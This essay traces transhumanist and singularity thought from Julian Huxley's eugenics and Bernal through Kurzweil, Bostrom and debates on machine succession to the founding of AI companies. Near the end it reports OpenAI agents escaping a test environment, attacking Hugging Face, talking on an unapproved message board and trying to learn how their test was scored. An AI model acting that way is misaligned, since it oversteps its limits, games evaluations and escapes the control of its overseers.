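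Huxley's scheme makes the move away from natural selection look like a continuation of evolution. If evolution is the whole process from hydrogen to humans, then replacing genes with teaching only changes how evolution proceeds. But each of Huxley's phases builds on the one before. Living things still consist of atoms, and people who learn from books still have bodies and genes. Nothing in the scheme suggests that a fourth phase would do without biology. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that evolution is really about minds or information and that living bodies are only a means.

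Huxley was equally sure that natural selection would produce little further progress. He defined progress as growing control over the environment and growing independence from it, and in 1950 he said that the evolution of man was the only large-scale example of such progress in about 10 million years. In his view, future progress therefore depended on humans alone. His definition almost guarantees that conclusion, because no other animal controls its surroundings as much as people do. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky instead measured progress by adaptability, a measure on which bacteria do very well.

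Huxley's friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest who studied fossils, had a similar scheme. He believed that a layer of thought, the "noösphere", was forming around the Earth and would culminate in a supreme consciousness he called Omega. Dunér shows that Huxley had published most of their shared ideas before they met in 1946, and that Teilhard credited Huxley with the idea that humans are evolution conscious of itself. Other scholars treat Teilhard as the source of Huxley's transhumanism. Teilhard, a Christian, thought evolution had a purpose and a destination, while Huxley thought it had a direction but no aim until people chose one, so people could fail.

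### Population and breeding

In the essay, Huxley asks for better schools and towns, and for "a concerted policy" to stop population growth, because the aim should be "quality of people, not mere quantity". In the book's preface he warns that humanity could otherwise become a cancer of the planet.

For Huxley, the word "quality" had eugenic connotations. He joined the Eugenics Society in 1925 and was president from 1959 to 1962, after the essay came out. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children. Huxley believed that human brains had evolved for small, immediate problems and could not cope with nuclear weapons or planning a modern economy. Culture was changing thousands of times faster than genes, so he thought people would have to change their genes deliberately.

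In the 1920s Julian Huxley supported segregating and sterilising people whom doctors labelled "feebleminded". In 1929 he and the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker planned a sterilisation clinic at a London hospital, but gave it up because of doubts about its legality. In *The Science of Life*, written around 1930, Huxley, the novelist H. G. Wells and Wells's son blamed much vice and poverty on "pockets of evil germ-plasm" (quoted in *‘More evolved than you’*). They also suggested that people they called unteachable might be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" into voluntary sterilisation.

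His views changed. In *We Europeans* (1935), he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon argued that "race" had no scientific meaning for humans, and he attacked the Nazi programme of compulsory sterilisation. He wanted governments to equalise diet and schooling, partly for their own sake and partly so that eugenicists could see which differences were hereditary. After the war he put more weight on persuasion, and he recommended that couples use frozen sperm from outstanding donors. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the geneticist Hermann Muller promoted the same idea under the name "germinal choice".

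Huxley's interest in eugenics was part of his transhumanism. In the published version of his 1951 lecture on transhumanism, he wrote that eugenics might one day provide "an overriding, long-term human motive".

Even apart from the cruelty of deciding who should have children, Huxley's plan was a weak way to reach his goal. Suppose that donors score two standard deviations above average on an intelligence test, that half of the variation in scores is genetic, and that one child in fifty has such a donor. Those children would score an average of about 7.5 points higher, or half a standard deviation, but the population average would rise by only about 0.15 points per generation. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genes to explain. Most of that rise probably came from better schooling, food and health,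 the means that Huxley described in the essay, which would make them much more effective than the donor plan he campaigned for.

Biologists objected too. In 1959 the zoologist Peter Medawar said of eugenics, "Twenty years ago it all seemed easy." By then geneticists knew that human heredity was much more complicated than early eugenicists had supposed.

### Replacing the body

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal imagined that people would live in ordinary bodies for 60 to 120 years. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, bathe it in fluid and connect it to artificial senses and limbs. Later, several brains might join into one compound mind, which could outlive its members by replacing them one at a time.

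Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and argued that mechanical man, though apparently a break with organic evolution, continued it more truly. Huxley's scheme lacks this premise. Bernal saw limbs as parasites that used up most of a worker's food, and he thought machines could take over nearly everything the body did for the brain. If the body is only a support system, replacing it loses nothing important. Huxley thought the highest product of evolution was a well-integrated personality, and it is much less clear that a brain in a cylinder would have one.

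Bernal did not expect everyone to agree to the operation. He thought the human race might split, with one section "developing a fully-balanced humanity" and the other groping beyond it. That balanced humanity sounds rather like what Huxley wanted.

In 1960 the engineer Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline proposed altering the body for a more modest reason, to keep astronauts alive. Their paper *Cyborgs and Space* compared sending people into space inside a bubble of air to a fish carrying a little water with it onto land. A fish that was a good engineer, they wrote, would change itself so that it could breathe air. They proposed the word "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism, for a person whose added devices regulate the body automatically. Their working example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that slowly released chemicals.

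Clynes and Kline wrote that space travel invites man to take an active part in his own biological evolution, but they stressed that the changes would not alter heredity. An astronaut's children would have ordinary bodies, and each new cyborg would need a new operation. "Evolution" here means adapting to a new environment, and the adaptation would spread like a technique, through teaching and manufacture. Their aim was closer to Huxley's than to Bernal's, since they wanted the devices to maintain the body so that the astronaut would be free to think, feel and explore.

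### From managing the species to changing oneself

In 1965 the American author D. S. Halacy introduced cyborgs to general readers and borrowed Huxley's "transhuman" as a name for a superior being aware of its own potential. Dunér traces the word from Halacy to the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 and used Halacy's book in his teaching. In 1989 Max More, then called Max O'Connor, reviewed FM-2030's *Are You a Transhuman?* in his new magazine, *Extropy*. A year later More published the essay from which he dates modern transhumanism.

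More says that he coined "transhumanism" independently and that Huxley never developed the idea into a philosophy. Dunér accepts that he may have coined it independently, but she found that a list of new words in *Extropy* in 1991 credited "transhuman" to Huxley and that a similar list in 1993 omitted the credit. More could easily have added "-ism" to a word already in use, as Huxley had done, so the evidence is consistent with either independent coinage or borrowing. Their ideas are still closely alike. Both men wanted to offer something in place of religion, saw present humans as an unfinished species, and compared humanity to a child that has to grow up and take charge.

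Huxley and More differed most over who should be in charge. Huxley had admired planning since the 1930s, served as the first head of the United Nations agency UNESCO, and wanted humanity to act together, whereas More distrusted central control of any kind. More named his *Extropian Principles* after "extropy", his term for the opposite of entropy, meaning a system's order, intelligence and capacity to grow. An early version listed boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, the economic idea, associated with Friedrich Hayek, that useful patterns such as prices and languages can arise from many people's choices without anyone designing them. By 1998 More had replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" and added "self-direction", which made the list sound less like a defence of free markets.

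More's view is in some ways closer to natural selection than Huxley's, because individuals would choose their own changes but nobody would choose the overall result. Huxley, by contrast, compared humanity to a managing director in charge of evolution.

### Choice without destiny

An international group including More and Nick Bostrom drafted the *Transhumanist Declaration* in 1998. The declaration does not mention evolution or a conscious universe. It predicts that technology will radically change humanity and may make ageing avoidable. It claims a moral right for "those who so wish" to use technology to extend their abilities and gain more control over their lives. It also warns that a war or disaster involving advanced technology could drive intelligent life extinct.

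Bostrom gave the reasoning in *Transhumanist Values* a few years later. He argued that, just as a chimpanzee can't appreciate philosophy or a complicated friendship, human brains may keep people from ways of living that they would value greatly if they could experience them. He concluded that the core value of transhumanism is the opportunity to explore those ways of living. Huxley had also compared human possibilities to a New World awaiting its Columbus, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a story about the cosmos and would work just as well if living things had never evolved.

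Basing the case for transhumanism on individual choice also separates it, at least in part, from the history of eugenics. Bostrom called the goal of creating a better world through a centrally imposed vision "passé", and the *Transhumanist FAQ* describes transhumanists as deeply suspicious of collectively orchestrated change. Dunér is right that the break with eugenics is less clean than this suggests. Huxley called it a travesty to picture eugenics as a matter of "eugenic policemen", though in the same decade he wanted society or the state to control the right to have children. Bostrom speculated in 2003 that some parents might find it easier to love a child with enhanced genes. The eugenicist Herbert Brewer had said much the same in 1935 about children conceived with sperm from selected donors.

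The principle is strongest when adults change themselves. It is weaker for genetic changes to embryos, since the child has no say and may pass the changes on.

Bostrom also saw that free choices could together lead to an outcome nobody wanted. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined a world of uploaded minds that can copy themselves. Minds that spent time on art or friendship would fall behind those that only worked and made copies, and eventually there might be no one left who enjoyed anything. He thought that preventing this might require a "singleton", a single decision-making power for the whole world, so someone who starts from individual choice can end up favoring central control.

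### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil revived the cosmic story in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), dividing the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information resides. The table lists them beside Huxley's phases.

| Kurzweil's epoch | Where the information is | Nearest phase in Huxley |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Cosmic |
| Biology | DNA | Biological |
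| Brains | Connections between neurons | Biological |
| Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Psychosocial |
| Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines working as one | None |
| The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout space | None |

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, each epoch leads to the next: DNA made it possible for brains to evolve, and brains invented technology. He expects the Singularity to begin with the fifth epoch, when people connect their brains to much faster machines. Intelligence then spreads from Earth until it organises matter everywhere. In 1957 Huxley thought the universe was already becoming conscious through a few human beings, while Kurzweil does not expect it to wake up until the last epoch.

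Kurzweil holds that information is what evolves and that living cells are only one place to store it. This premise has the same role in his argument as Bernal's view of the body has in Bernal's. If the premise is true, moving a mind from neurons to silicon continues evolution just as the move from DNA to brains did. But a reader who thinks evolution is about living things has no reason to count the move to silicon as evolution, and Kurzweil's sequence of epochs doesn't provide one.

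Kurzweil insists that the intelligence beyond the Singularity will still represent human civilisation, which he says is already a civilisation of humans and machines. But he also forecasts that non-biological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100. He expects the new intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who stay unenhanced, though serving them will take only a trivial part of the intelligences' ability. On these figures, the biological part of a merged civilisation would be too small to measure, so "merger" better describes the start of the process than its end.

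### Improved, merged or succeeded

Huxley, Kurzweil and Moravec describe different futures for the same family. In Huxley's, the great-grandchildren are still recognisably human, but they are healthier and wiser and use far more of their abilities. In Kurzweil's, family members who choose to merge with machines may still be alive, with most of their thinking going on in machines. In Moravec's, the most capable descendants are robots, which he called our "mind children". He expected people to benefit from the robots' work for a time and then "silently fade away" like aged parents. He thought little would be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about us.

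All three men described their futures as a further stage of evolution, but they disagreed about what has to survive. Huxley wanted humanity to continue. Kurzweil cares most about the continuity of minds, so he accepts a gradual transfer to new hardware. Moravec was content for machines to carry on human culture. Moravec's future is the easiest to reach, since it needs only capable machines and no safe way of joining them to brains. It also offers the least to anyone who supports transhumanism in order to live longer. Moravec suggested, however, that people could keep up by moving their minds into computers, which would make his future more like Kurzweil's.

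### One surge or many choices

Transhumanists who agree about the goal can disagree about whether a singularity is the way to reach it. More and Kurzweil debated this on Kurzweil's website in 2002. More described several versions of the Singularity, including a wall beyond which nobody can see and superintelligent machines taking control of events. He preferred the idea of a surge, which people would experience as a fast period of history. He also worried about "passive singularitarians", who wait for the Singularity as some Christians wait for the Rapture.

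Under More's principles, progress comes from people who choose to transform themselves, so belief in an inevitable Singularity could weaken the effort that progress depends on.

Kurzweil also rejected passivity. He thought that the overall trend emerges from the work of a great many people and is predictable even though individual projects are not. Similarly, insurers can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

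But a trend that depends on people's choices can also end when they choose differently, just as population growth stopped accelerating once couples wanted smaller families.

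## Is redesigning ourselves evolution, and would that make it good?

Julian Huxley, Kurzweil and More all described deliberate change as a continuation of evolution. Readers can easily take this to mean both that redesigning ourselves is part of the process that produced humans and that it is therefore good. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, and critics have attacked both.

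### No ladder and no foresight

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued against the common picture of evolution as a climb from simple creatures to complex ones. Life began at about the lowest complexity a living thing can have, so it could hardly become simpler. Gould compared its history to a drunk staggering at random between a wall and a gutter, who always ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other way. Similarly, the maximum complexity of life can rise over time even if selection doesn't generally favour complexity. Most living things are still bacteria, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors.

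Gould also thought that if the history of life could start again, it would probably not produce anything like humans. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, disagrees, because eyes and large brains have evolved independently several times. But even if he is right that something like humans was likely to evolve, that doesn't make humans a goal of evolution, and we can't learn from the repeated evolution of eyes what should follow them.

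In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), the philosopher Mary Midgley called the mistaken picture of evolution as a steady upward climb the "escalator fallacy". Her examples included the biochemist William Day, who forecast a superior species called Omega man, with powers beyond our comprehension. Kurzweil's six epochs have the same weakness, since they include only the events that led to humans and computers, though an equally accurate six-epoch history could end with beetles.

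Andrew Askland, a legal scholar, objected in 2011 to the phrase "directed evolution". According to ASU News' *Professor's article published in international journal*, he argued that the enhancements transhumanists favour do not follow the models and processes of evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot start from a need as an engineer does.

Still, foresight alone doesn't rule out evolution. Biologists usually define evolution as change in the heritable traits of a population over generations, whatever the cause, and Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who chose which pigeons to mate. By this definition, edited genes count as evolution if children inherit them and they become more common, but brain implants don't count because they aren't inherited.

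Bostrom feared a world of competing uploads, in which the types that made the most copies of themselves would become common whether or not anyone wanted them to. Of the scenarios for redesigning ourselves, this may be both the furthest from biology and the closest to natural selection. Deliberate redesign could therefore replace natural selection for a while and then bring it back in a faster form.

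### When culture does the inheriting

Transhumanists can reply that genes are only one means of inheritance. In Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, More writes that further evolution depends more on the products of our minds, and that technology may make chromosomes "almost vestigial" to our identity. Gould accepted that culture changes people quickly but preferred to call this "cultural change" rather than evolution, because people pass on what they learn directly and separate traditions often merge, whereas animal species that have split seldom rejoin.

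Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, agree that culture works differently from genes, but they think this is why it is winning. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, argued that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance. Their follow-up, published in 2025, explains its speed with an equation that animal breeders use:

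change per year = h²S / G

Here S is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, h² is the share of that difference that passes on, and G is the length of a generation in years. Suppose the parents are ten units above average and half the difference passes on. With 25-year generations, the average rises by 0.2 units a year. Now suppose pupils copy teachers who are ten units above average, keep only a tenth of the difference, and become teachers themselves after a year. The average then rises by one unit a year, five times as fast.

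For nearly two million years early humans made stone tools that hardly changed. Waring and Wood take this as evidence that genes once limited culture. Now culture often solves a problem before genes can respond. Eyeglasses correct poor sight, and Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died. A daughter born by Caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself, so the operation also makes people more dependent on hospitals.

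Because hospitals are the work of groups, Waring and Wood draw the bolder conclusion that humans are undergoing an evolutionary transition in individuality. In such a transition, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that selection acts on as a whole, as when single cells evolved into animals. The biologist Stephen Stearns had suggested that the human transition had stalled because migration keeps mixing the genes of different groups. Waring and Wood answer that the groups only need to differ in culture, and that they can do so while their genes mix.

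### What would confirm the shift from genes to groups?

In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, the preprint of the follow-up, Waring and Wood propose two measures that should approach 1 as the transition nears completion. The first is culture's share of the differences between people that come from culture and genes combined. The second is the share of the variation in reproductive success that lies between groups. For example, if people in two equally large countries average two and four surviving children, the gap between the countries adds a variance of 1. If the variance within each country is 2, the difference between countries accounts for a third of the total.

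Nobody has tracked either measure over human history. Waring and Wood say that the transition is far from complete and that genes still strongly shape human traits. The measure for culture is also flawed because it counts differences between people. If every child went to an equally good school, culture would do more for reading than before, but the measure would fall because the remaining differences in reading ability would be more genetic.

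The measure for groups has a different problem. The countries with the best hospitals and schools generally have the fewest children, so they score low on the usual measure of fitness. Waring and Wood can reply that culture spreads through learning as well as births, but then the number of children no longer measures what they need to measure.

Nejad Kourki (2025) makes the more basic objection in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* that societies do not normally reproduce. Natural selection can favour things that last longer, grow larger or leave more offspring. The biologist Daniel McShea argues that only selection for more offspring builds the complex adaptations seen in organisms, and that societies mostly evolve by lasting or growing. McShea adds that human specialisation is mostly reversible. An accountant can become a nurse, but a nerve cell in an adult can't become a liver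 cell.

Defenders could point to colonies that copied the laws and language of a parent country, but such cases are rare compared with conquest and imitation. Nejad Kourki's objection seems right, but it is compatible with the more modest claim that culture is a major new way of storing and passing on information. Transhumanists who call technology a form of evolution can rely on that claim without arguing that societies are organisms.

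### Could people and AI become one organism?

Complex cells arose when one microbe began living inside another and the two became a single reproducing unit. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued that growing dependence might eventually turn humans and AI into one unit too. Bownds (2025) reprinted the paper's opening.

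The signs listed in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) include AI's influence on people's choice of partner, and a loop in which people train AI systems that then change how people behave. These are signs of dependence, but weak evidence of a new organism. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that inheritance has to run one way. The loop between people and AI looks much like two people revising a theory by exchanging drafts, where each influences the other and neither is the parent.

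Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets a stricter test. Combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce as units and pass on their joint traits. He describes three ways they might come closer to meeting it.

| Possible route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems influence which people succeed | No | No |
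| AI lineages copy themselves, vary and form partnerships with people | Yes | Yes, if the partners become reliably coupled |
| Parents hand on AI systems to their children | As part of the family | Yes |

Rainey considers the last route the clearest. His example, from *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), is a society in which every child receives an AI system derived from those the parents used. An observer would then check whether children's systems resemble their parents' more than strangers', and whether some combinations leave more descendants than others. At present, hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, which companies update centrally, so a child's chatbot is much like a stranger's.

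Companies may come closer than families to reproducing as a unit. If a firm's routines and training were stored in its AI system, someone could copy the system, recruit new people and found a recognisable offspring of the first firm. Even then, the firm might be a single unit only for natural selection. Shi (2026) notes in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that becoming one mind would take additional organisation.

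In the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey does not predict that people and AI will merge, or assume that people would be in charge if they did. The mitochondrion, which supplies a cell's energy, descends from a microbe that moved into another cell and has since lost most of its genes. People might similarly become an essential but subordinate part, and having invented AI would not protect them. Hochberg is more relaxed, and says that the parts also lost autonomy in earlier transitions, but that the result was more stable organisation. However, people, unlike cells, have plans of their own that they would have to give up.

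### Two Huxleys on what evolution can teach

In 1893 Julian's grandfather, Thomas Henry Huxley, gave a lecture at Oxford called *Evolution and Ethics*. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, accepted that moral feelings had probably evolved. But immoral feelings had evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Knowing how a feeling arose doesn't show whether we should act on it, just as fully explaining how the sense of beauty evolved would not make an ugly thing beautiful.

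He also warned against hearing "fittest" as "best", since the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae if the northern hemisphere cooled enough. He concluded that social progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" of competition and helping as many people as possible to survive. The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (2015) calls the lecture the classic case against social Darwinism, the attempt to draw social rules from the struggle for existence. Seth observed at the time, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, that the conclusion sounded rather like a recantation.

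The philosopher John Dewey, in an 1898 paper also called *Evolution and Ethics*, objected that people are part of nature and can't fight it from outside. A gardener who keeps out weeds is using some natural forces to control others. In human society, the traits that help people survive include self-restraint and care for others. This objection weakens the image of a war between humanity and the cosmos, but it doesn't affect the main argument, because a trait that helps people survive could still be cruel.

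Thomas Huxley wanted human nature to change, and he thought much could be done to change it because people had already turned a relative of the wolf into a dog that guards sheep. He could therefore have supported some kinds of enhancement, but only for moral reasons that did not come from evolution.

Julian Huxley tried to answer his grandfather fifty years later in the same lecture series, with *Evolutionary ethics* (1943). He argued that the conflict disappears if evolution includes human history, in which people develop through learning and choice as well as struggle. He held that evolution as a whole then has a direction, towards growing control and independence, which he called progress. He judged right and wrong by whether something keeps development open or blocks it, and drew from this a duty to respect individuals and give them opportunities. Both lectures appear in Huxley and Huxley's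 *Evolution and ethics* (1947).

Julian Huxley's values were attractive, but they did not come from evolution. Evolution also produced tapeworms, and he counted only the trends he valued as progress. If biologists had discovered that life was tending towards simplicity, he would surely not have concluded that people should become simpler. The Nazis, whom Britain was fighting when he spoke, also claimed that nature justified their politics, and he needed a moral standard to explain why they had misread it. That standard could have supported his conclusions without the biology.

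Values have to come from somewhere, and the needs of evolved creatures are a reasonable place to look. This is Julian Huxley's best defence, but people can study what makes human lives go well without supposing that the universe is heading anywhere. Transhumanism doesn't need that supposition either. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, argues that people can have a duty to pursue enhancement even if historical progress is an illusion and the future looks bleak. Wood is similarly careful about culture, saying in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* that evolution can produce "both good solutions and brutal outcomes".

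### Should people welcome machine successors?

The question matters most when the next stage would have no humans in it. Moravec was content for robots to replace people, because he regarded them as humanity's children. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), has given a fuller argument. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he made four points:

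1. No single authority speaks for humanity or can decide its course.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession by machines or by augmented people is inevitable. He described it as a major stage in the history of the universe, in which things that intelligent beings design take over from things that replicate. He said people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

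Some accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, rely on physics instead. A pseudonymous 2022 manifesto for "effective accelerationism" held that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this tendency along. It expressed no special loyalty to biological life. One of its writers was later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Thomas Huxley's argument applies here too, since a tendency in physics is no more a moral guide than a tendency in biology.

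A much better argument for machine successors appeals to what people value rather than to evolution. Much of what people value in humanity is what minds do and feel, such as curiosity, love, humour and understanding. If machines could have these too, favouring humans merely because they are made of cells would look like a prejudice. Given enough time, ordinary evolution would also change our descendants beyond recognition, and few people think that a tragedy. If humanity must end one day, a universe full of flourishing minds is surely better than an empty one.

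But this argument depends on machines having experiences, and nobody knows how to test whether they do. If Anil Seth is right that consciousness depends on being alive, succession might leave a universe full of impressive activity that nobody experiences. That error would be permanent, so the uncertainty is a strong reason to wait.

The comparison with children also leaves out the people who are alive now. Children usually outlive parents who would have died anyway, and decent children don't force their parents out of their homes. Machines that took people's livelihoods or lives would wrong those people, however well the machines went on to live. Moravec imagined people fading away quietly but did not explain what would happen to those who refused.

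The charge of prejudice is harder to settle. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that loyalty to humanity differs from racism. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and he thought a person could reasonably side with humans anyway. Similarly, people love their families without believing them superior to others. Such loyalty can justify protecting humanity, but it doesn't show that a machine's life would matter less.

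Sutton's premises create another difficulty. If nobody can control the course of AI, nobody can ensure that the successors will be curious, kind or even conscious, so there is little reason to be proud of them in advance. If people can shape what the successors are like, they can probably also influence when they arrive, which makes succession less inevitable than he claims. And just as a friend's death is inevitable but still bad, succession could be bad even if it is inevitable.

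A defender could make the weaker claim that succession by machines would be welcome if it were gradual and voluntary and there were good evidence that the machines had lives worth living. Many critics could accept that claim, but meeting its conditions would require a good deal of control over events, and the claim gives no reason to hurry.

### Evolution as a warning

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg make a more modest argument from evolution in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They compare the human organism to a complicated machine that an amateur wants to improve. Before trying an enhancement, they argue, people should ask why humans haven't already evolved it if it is such a good idea. If nobody has a good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

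In 1999, Joe Tsien's laboratory engineered mice that learned and remembered better than ordinary mice. Other researchers later found that these mice also reacted more strongly to lasting pain. That side effect may be why natural selection had not favored the stronger memory.

Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer, one of which is that conditions have changed. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal when food was scarce, but people who now eat too much could fuel one. Larger heads at birth are also less dangerous where surgeons can perform a Caesarean.

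Evolution also selects for something different from what people want. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, so it would never have produced reliable contraception, which many people value highly.

The last is that selection could not reach the better design. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two cause a serious disease. Suppose that, where malaria is common, people with no copy have 15 per cent fewer surviving children than people with one, and that people with two copies have none. The gene then settles at a frequency of 0.15/(0.15 + 1), or about 13 per cent. About 23 per cent of babies have one copy and 1.7 per cent have two. Everyone would do best with one copy, but selection can't keep a population in that state, because a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit both copies. Genetic engineers could in principle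 avoid the problem by putting both versions of the gene on the same chromosome in everyone, so that parents would pass them on together.

The test assumes only that selection has been effective at a particular task under particular conditions, not that nature is good. It works best for small changes to old and heavily tested parts of the body, such as the heart or the immune system. It is less reliable when people want an excuse, since almost anyone can invent a story about why conditions have changed. It helps little with Moravec's robots, because natural selection has never tested a design like theirs.

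## How did the singularity move from fiction into AI companies and politics?

Science-fiction writers described machines that design better machines before Good or Vinge did. In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", mathematicians spend years designing a machine brain, use it to design a more complicated one, and repeat the process for ten steps. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces the idea back to a 1932 story by John W. Campbell. Asimov's Machines run the world economy and have become too complex for anyone to check. They quietly sideline their opponents, and the story's robot expert finds this reassuring, since the Machines cannot make humanity unhappy.

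The idea became a movement when people who took it as a forecast began to organise. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and Bostrom later recalled that many people first came across transhumanist ideas on its email list. Bostrom was active on the list as a graduate student, as was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never attended graduate school and who in 1996, as a teenager, wrote an essay urging people to bring about the Singularity as soon as possible. The list's main legacy was a group of people who were used to treating machine superintelligence as a practical problem.

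In 2000 Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build such a machine. Within a few years he had concluded that a superintelligent machine would not be kind by default, and the institute began studying how to give one safe goals. Its technical work has contributed little to present AI systems, but its worry about unsafe superintelligence spread widely.

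The institute also ran the Singularity Summits, which began at Stanford in 2006 with Kurzweil as the main speaker. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, gave the institute money and spoke at the events, where researchers with unfashionable ambitions could meet someone able to fund them. Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008 with funding from Google and other firms, presented a more optimistic version of the idea to entrepreneurs and executives. In 2012 Google's co-founder Larry Page personally invited Kurzweil to become a director of engineering. The appointment did more to make the idea respectable than to advance Google's AI methods, since other Google researchers designed the type of neural network behind today's language models.

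### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

The clearest link to a major AI company is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg has said that reading Kurzweil around 2001 convinced him that human-level AI could arrive in the late 2020s. In 2008 he finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch awarded him a prize for his work. He and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, where Hassabis hoped to meet Thiel. Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014.

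OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that purchase. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, says that he and Page fell out over whether it would matter if machines replaced people, and that Page called him a "speciesist". Fisher and Severini note that Musk, Thiel and Sam Altman all endorsed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI with several others that December.

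In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in human-level AI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky, who now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, did not take this as a compliment. Altman may have been teasing him, but the documented meetings and investments support his account. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had backed both DeepMind and Yudkowsky's institute, led its first large funding round.

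The movement supplied an ambition, a fear and some early money, but the methods came from ordinary machine-learning research. Even without the movement, large companies would have invested heavily in neural networks after their success at image recognition in 2012, though they might have been slower to make general intelligence the stated goal.

### A gentle singularity

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He argued that people quickly get used to each advance, so that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". In his account, an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind to someone partway along it, but it is smooth throughout. He expected that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

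Altman's essay combines three ideas that Yudkowsky had separated in 2007: Vinge's event horizon, the takeoff of the intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil's smooth curve. The event horizon metaphor suits a gentle transition, since a person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. But that person could never come back, and Altman says little about this irreversibility.

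He also undercuts his own reassurance. He calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and imagines a decade's worth of research taking a year or a month. He then cites the Industrial Revolution as evidence that people adapt to new work, but they had generations to do so, and would have only a tenth of that time if change came ten times as fast.

Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default is that it won't be. This objection is separate from the question of how fast change happens. A change can feel manageable every month and still end badly, so most people's experience of the first few years is weak evidence of how it will end.

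Altman forecast in the essay that 2026 would bring systems able to find new insights, and the year's results in mathematics have borne this out. By July 2026 he was saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He said this days after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk also wrote that the Singularity had come, in a comment on a post about that attack and other advances.

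Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these agents were trying to complete a task people had assigned until OpenAI shut them down. Jackson seems right about the singularity but a little too reassuring about the agents. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of them had joined the attack and that agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, which nobody had asked them to do.

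### What the other leaders mean

Demis Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He later explained in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". In this sense the singularity has no date or horizon, and it would be hard to show that it had failed to arrive.

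Hassabis made a more definite forecast in a July essay, described in Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. He estimated the impact of human-level AI at "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". Taken literally, that is a hundred times as much change per year, or ten industrial revolutions in about a decade. He also wrote that commercial and geopolitical competition was outpacing researchers' understanding of the risks. He proposed an American standards body, funded largely by the industry, to which companies would show their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

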